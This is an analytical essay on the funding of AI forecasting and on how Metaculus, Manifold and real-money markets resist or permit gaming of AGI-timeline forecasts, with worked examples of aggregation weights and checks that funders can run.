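In early 2026, Coefficient Giving was inviting proposals for AI systems that make forecasts or help people reason, and planned to award $8 million to $10 million. On 25 February, it updated its *Request for Proposals* to announce that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still review proposals, but expected to fund fewer than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI.

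Neither notice gives a reason for the closure or mentions gaming or biased forecasts. The description of the closed fund still praises forecasting and says that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers often predict how their grants will turn out and check the results.

The change could make sponsor dependence slightly worse. A forecaster may now get money from the same fund as AI safety projects, and a forecast that AGI is close would strengthen the case for enlarging that fund. But forecasters may also have to compete with those projects, which gives the funder more reason to ask what a forecast is for. Forecasters have at least one other place to apply, the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds is launching as it closes the Long-Term Future Fund. The new fund will support forecasting along with AI safety and governance.

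### Whether forecasting has earned its money

In late April 2026, mabramov argued that donors should stop funding forecasting. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. By his estimate, donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on it. He could point to hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria as results of other grants, but he knew of hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. He argued that donors had mostly paid for platforms and tools, and that they would mostly pay for teams to answer important questions if forecasts were so useful. He suspected that forecasting survived because the movement's members enjoy it.

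*Forecasting is Not Overrated and It's Probably Funded Appropriately* (2026), by a Manifold user who signs as Ben, puts Coefficient Giving's share at about $50 million over close to a decade. The post calls this ten million a year, but it is nearer to five. Ben agrees that tens of millions more would probably bring a poor return. But he thinks the early money for Metaculus and Manifold was very well spent, because tens of thousands of people now use the sites for information, much as they use Wikipedia. Mabramov replied that nobody had shown that these people make better decisions.

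Another user reported using prediction markets on nuclear war to decide when to evacuate a conference venue and how many emergency bags to keep there. Aguirre told Filan that he thinks some people left Ukraine because Metaculus gave a higher chance of war than most people expected. These decisions concerned events that could happen within months, so they provide little evidence about the value of forecasting a date for AGI.

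Rosenberg says much of his institute's influence is confidential. It has advised senior US national security officials, and its work has informed AI companies' policies on handling increasingly capable models. Outsiders can partly check one example he gives. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and progress on those tests turned out to have little bearing on their disagreements about AI's impact. Rosenberg says the institute was told that these findings helped prompt Open Philanthropy to offer grants for better tests, and the funder's announcement cites the tournament. The funder apparently changed what it paid for because of forecasts, though not forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

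He also concedes that forecasting has fallen far short of what he hoped for, and that he has been "underwhelmed" by how well experts and superforecasters predict AI progress. One commenter objected that influence isn't necessarily good, because if superforecasters underestimate the risk of extinction, their advice may have made the companies' policies worse.

Mabramov told Rosenberg that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it, and offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the private evidence. He also wanted an estimate of how much money the institute's work had affected. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a researcher working on a platform for predicting social science results suggested making such an estimate by asking what share of an organisation's spending its forecasts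 inform and how much they improve that spending.

The institute's latest general grant comes to about $3.4 million a year. If its forecasts made the grants they inform 10% more valuable, they would have to inform about $34 million of grants a year to pay for themselves. That is 3.4% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety, security and field-building in 2026. If the improvement were only 1%, they would have to inform about a third of that $1 billion. The 10% and 1% figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out any benefit to governments and companies. The institute's forecasts could plausibly reach the $34 million level, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they do.

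### If few people act on forecasts

If mabramov is right, forecasters also have less to gain from gaming. In the earlier example, a forecaster who believed 30%, and cared little about accuracy (w = 0.25), did best to report 40%, because the expected benefit from funding was k = 0.05. Suppose this forecaster learns that the funder is only a tenth as likely to respond to the number. Then k falls to 0.005, and the best report is

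0.30 + 0.005 / (2 × 0.25) = 0.31

However, a forecast that nobody uses does less for the forecaster's reputation, so w may also fall. If w fell to a tenth of its old value, the best report would again be 40%. The funder would lose less from the distortion, but the published number would be just as wrong.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive may also be an exception to the rule that forecasts have little effect. Aguirre told Filan that once people have defined a question carefully, hardly anyone cares whether the answer is 70% or 80%, and that Metaculus had been of "surprisingly little" use to his own institute. But he thought people in AI safety cared quite a lot whether the Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2030 or 2035. In an earlier debate in the comments on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*, one commenter called the platforms that Open Philanthropy had funded underwhelming. Another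 guessed that research on AI timelines had redirected more charitable money than any other research in the past few years. Both could be right, since individual researchers, not platforms, produced much of that research. If they are, someone who wanted to shift money with a forecast would do better to publish an influential report than to move the Metaculus median.

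## What platforms do against gaming

Metaculus has several features that make its forecasts harder to distort, though it introduced most of them to improve accuracy or keep competitions fair. These features limit the influence of a lone troll or someone with ten accounts, but they are much less effective against a group of real people who agree with one another.

### How forecasts are combined

Taking a median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but it doesn't help when many people are biased in the same direction. Metaculus wants a figure that resists outliers but still responds to big changes in opinion, and its aim is accuracy rather than preventing gaming.

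To give recent forecasts more weight, Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast and ranks them all from oldest to newest. The nth forecast gets a weight proportional to

e^√n

The formula weights forecasts only by their order, so a forecast loses influence when other people forecast after it, not simply because time passes. On a question with N forecasters, about √N people have to forecast or update to change the community prediction substantially. For the general AGI question, with about 1,900 forecasters, that is 44 people. If all 1,900 forecasts still stand, the newest 44 have about 40% of the total weight, and the newest one has about 1.2%, or 22 times an equal share.

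Recency weighting reduces the influence of stale forecasts but increases the influence of a sudden burst of new ones. Established forecasters can respond by "reaffirming" an old forecast, which resubmits it as a new one.

Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically after 10% of the question's lifetime has passed since the forecast was made, unless the user updates it, reaffirms it or changes this setting. The general AGI question runs for 179 years, so a forecast made today could stay active until 2044 without any action from the user.

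Weighting people by their track record would be a better defence against a crowd of newcomers, who have no record yet. Metaculus used to do this in a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, but stopped supporting it in November 2024 and doesn't explain why in its FAQ. Weighting barely improved accuracy on questions that resolved in 2021, when the weighted figure had a Brier score of 0.107 and the ordinary one 0.108 (lower is better). According to the FAQ, the weighted figure was also hidden until a question closed, which for the general AGI question means 2199. And a good record on short-term questions doesn't show that someone can predict when AGI will arrive, or that they have no stake in the answer.

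### Hidden forecasts and account rules

When a question opens, Metaculus temporarily hides the community prediction so that the first few forecasts don't influence everyone else. This also limits copying, because some scores count only the forecast a person has in place when the community prediction is revealed. However, Barnett's general AGI question opened on 23 August 2020, and Metaculus recorded the forecasts for these scores two days later. Forecasters have been able to see the community prediction for more than six years since.

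Metaculus allows one entry per person in its competitions and disqualifies anyone who enters again using another email address, identity or device. Forecasts must be the entrant's own work. Employees of Metaculus or a competition's sponsor can't enter, nor can their close families. These rules protect the prize money, but the general AGI question has no prize pool of its own.

Metaculus's community guidelines apply more widely. They ban impersonation, abuse and spam. A violation leads to a week's suspension, and repeated violations lead to a permanent ban. The guidelines don't mention second accounts or coordinated forecasting.

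Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default, so nobody can openly flood a question with automated forecasts. An AI system's forecast still counts if a person submits it as their own. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots are close to the community prediction in accuracy but behind Metaculus's paid professionals, so excluding bots doesn't obviously keep out bad forecasts.

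The professionals, called Pro Forecasters, are the hardest group for an outsider to join. Metaculus usually requires at least 75 resolved questions across several subjects, a year of experience, and high scores for both accuracy and written comments. Pro Forecasters provide clients with well-explained forecasts. A sudden crowd of newcomers can't affect their answer, but each member of a small panel has more influence, and the client still chooses the question. They also cost money, and in the discussion of *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, one commenter compared five experts at $200 an hour with 200 anonymous volunteers and said they had never seen good data on which is the better use of a fixed budget.

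### Changing the outcome or its official reading

None of these defences helps if someone changes the event a question asks about, or persuades the person who settles the question to interpret it differently. Metaculus tries to avoid questions that would give people a reason to do something illegal or harmful to change the answer, but it would be neither illegal nor harmful for an AI company to rush out a demonstration to settle an AGI question.

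An announcement alone can settle some forecasting questions. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been achieved* resolves to "yes" if a government formally makes that claim using the term, such as when a US official announces that OpenAI has achieved AGI. A government could therefore make the answer "yes" without any new technology. Beck (2024), in *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025*, asked about a company's claim. Both questions are reasonable, but readers will be misled if they take either probability as the chance of AGI itself.

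Loose criteria cause a different problem by leaving it unclear how a market will resolve. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve "yes" if industry experts agreed that it had happened. One user refused to bet, saying that industry experts are biased, and asked for a test that a system either passes or fails. After the creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, traders were asked whether the market should copy the outcome of another market, based on a Turing test. That would have changed what they were betting on after they had bought their shares.

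Forecasters who expect the platform to interpret a question leniently will also raise the forecast before the question resolves. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by a certain year and that, if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance the platform will accept a weaker system by then. They should report 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 44%.

Precise criteria reduce this gap. Metaculus' *Question writing* advises authors to plan for odd outcomes, such as a data source that stops publishing, and to leave the final decision to Metaculus. Metaculus staff normally reject questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, but they make exceptions for important ones.

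When a dispute arises, Metaculus's administrators can clarify an open question, but they consider whether the change would be unfair to people who have already forecast. They resolve a question as "ambiguous" if they can't establish what happened, and annul it if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. They can also correct a resolution later. Anyone who first complains about the wording after a question closes needs stronger evidence, which encourages people to raise problems early. For questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, which may be a single person.

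These procedures mainly protect forecasters' scores. Metaculus considers it good form for people arguing about a resolution to disclose how many points they would win. It doesn't suggest in its guidelines that they disclose a grant or an employer, though either could matter far more than points on an AGI question.

Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* explains that somebody proposes an outcome on Polymarket and others can dispute it through a system called the UMA Oracle. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes voters who insisted on waiting for the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, before counting a president's executive orders, although the White House website already had the number. This strictness makes it harder to win a dispute by reading the rules loosely. But if an AGI contract named a company's announcement as its source, the same strictness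 would favour paying out on the announcement.

### Real-money markets

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchanges that offer event contracts, including Kalshi and Polymarket's American exchange. The Commodity Exchange Act makes it illegal to manipulate a contract's price or try to. A 2011 CFTC rule also prohibits fraud, including some trading on confidential information in breach of a duty. Regulated exchanges must have and enforce their own rules against manipulation. Polymarket's original international site developed outside this system.

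Market manipulation is illegal even when the manipulator loses money. The CFTC has pursued traders who accepted losses in one market because the price they created there made a larger position elsewhere more valuable. Buying AGI contracts at a loss to mislead a funder would be similar, except that the buyer would be hoping for a grant. The law probably covers this, but no case appears to have tested it. The CFTC would have to prove intent and, for a completed price manipulation, that the price was artificial. The second is hard to prove when nobody knows the right price for a contract on AGI by 2030. A trader who sincerely expects AGI soon can buy as much as the exchange allows, even if the purchase moves the price a long way.

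Insider trading rules can stop an AI company's employee from profiting from an unannounced result, but they may also keep out the person best able to correct a false price.

The CFTC has just finished two more rules, and neither changes much for AGI forecasts. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities under a reporting system that starts on 29 January 2027. This should make it easier to find one person behind several accounts, but funders who look at the price still won't know who is trading. The other rule, which came out on 4 December, concerns whether contracts on certain listed activities, including war and terrorism, are against the public interest (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). CFTC trading rules don't cover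 the Metaculus date, because nobody trades on Metaculus.

### A hundred sincere newcomers

Suppose an online community that expects AGI soon encourages its members to join Metaculus, and 100 of them forecast on the general AGI question in the same week. Each has one account and honestly reports a 50% chance of AGI by late March 2028 and an 80% chance by early November 2030. The 1,900 existing forecasters give 25% and 50% for the same dates, matching the crowd forecast in the reading probably from July 2026.

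With equal weights, the newcomers would move the median about two months earlier. Under Metaculus's formula, they get about 69% of the weight, roughly 40 times as much per person as the existing forecasters, compared with five times in the earlier example. The next table shows how the effect fades as existing forecasters reaffirm their views. It assumes that all the old forecasts still stand and uses a straight line between the two dates.

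| Existing forecasters who have since reaffirmed | Newcomers' share of the weight | Shift in the median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 23 months earlier |
| 100 | 22% | 8 months earlier |
| 200 | 7% | 2 to 3 months earlier |

The newcomers have broken none of the rules described above. They are real people with one account each, and the hidden period ended years ago. Weighting by track record might have reduced their influence, and a professional panel would have excluded them. A ban on coordination might not apply to them. The *Community Guidelines* of Dissmarket, a small forecasting site, prohibit users from coordinating to move the crowd's figure "in a direction you know to be misleading". These newcomers believe they are making it more accurate, and they may be right.

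No major platform appears to have published a policy on people using forecasts for advocacy. The closest statement from Metaculus is that its questions aren't polls, because it asks forecasters for their predictions and not their preferences. That rules out submitting a forecast one doesn't believe, but it doesn't address recruiting people who do believe it.

### What a reader can check

A funder who sees the date jump can first look at how many people have joined. The general AGI question had these figures:

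| Reading | Median | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 1,499 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | About 1,800 |
| Probably July 2026 | November 2030 | About 1,900 |

About 300 people joined while the forecast date moved three and a half years later, and about 100 joined while it moved nearly three years earlier. Those hundred newcomers could have produced much of the second shift if they all arrived just before the date was recorded, but existing forecasters may have changed their minds instead, and the counts aren't enough to tell which happened. Metaculus could make this easier to check by publishing an equal-weight median beside its usual recency-weighted one. If only the recency-weighted median jumped, a small number of recent forecasts would be the likely cause.

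The timing of a jump can also hint at its cause. If the date moves within days of a major AI result, the news is a plausible cause, although an organised group could choose the same week. A jump with no news is more suspicious, and the comments may explain it. Between the October and July readings, comments on the question rose only from 626 to 670, so many forecasters probably left no explanation.

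Other sources can help if the reader compares how far their forecast dates have moved, not the dates themselves. A recruited panel such as LEAP is especially useful, but it runs surveys only occasionally, and its members may react more slowly to the same news.

Comparing answers to linked questions provides another check. In the July reading, Metaculus forecasters put weak AGI in September 2027 and the first superintelligent AI 28 months later, in January 2030. That is ten months before the median for general AI, which is inconsistent if a superintelligent system should also pass the general test. The mismatch isn't evidence of gaming, because only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question and medians from different questions don't add exactly. But a funder could get a different impression of the timeline depending on which Metaculus page they read.

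Forecasters are scored on short-range questions within months, so it is harder to distort those forecasts without hurting their scores. People with real evidence that AGI is closer should usually also expect faster progress on AI tests whose results are due soon. Readers can therefore check a shift in AGI forecasts against short-range ones, but only on tests where the expected score still has room to rise. The median forecast for the best score before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, was already 96.5%, so even a large shift towards earlier AGI could hardly raise it.
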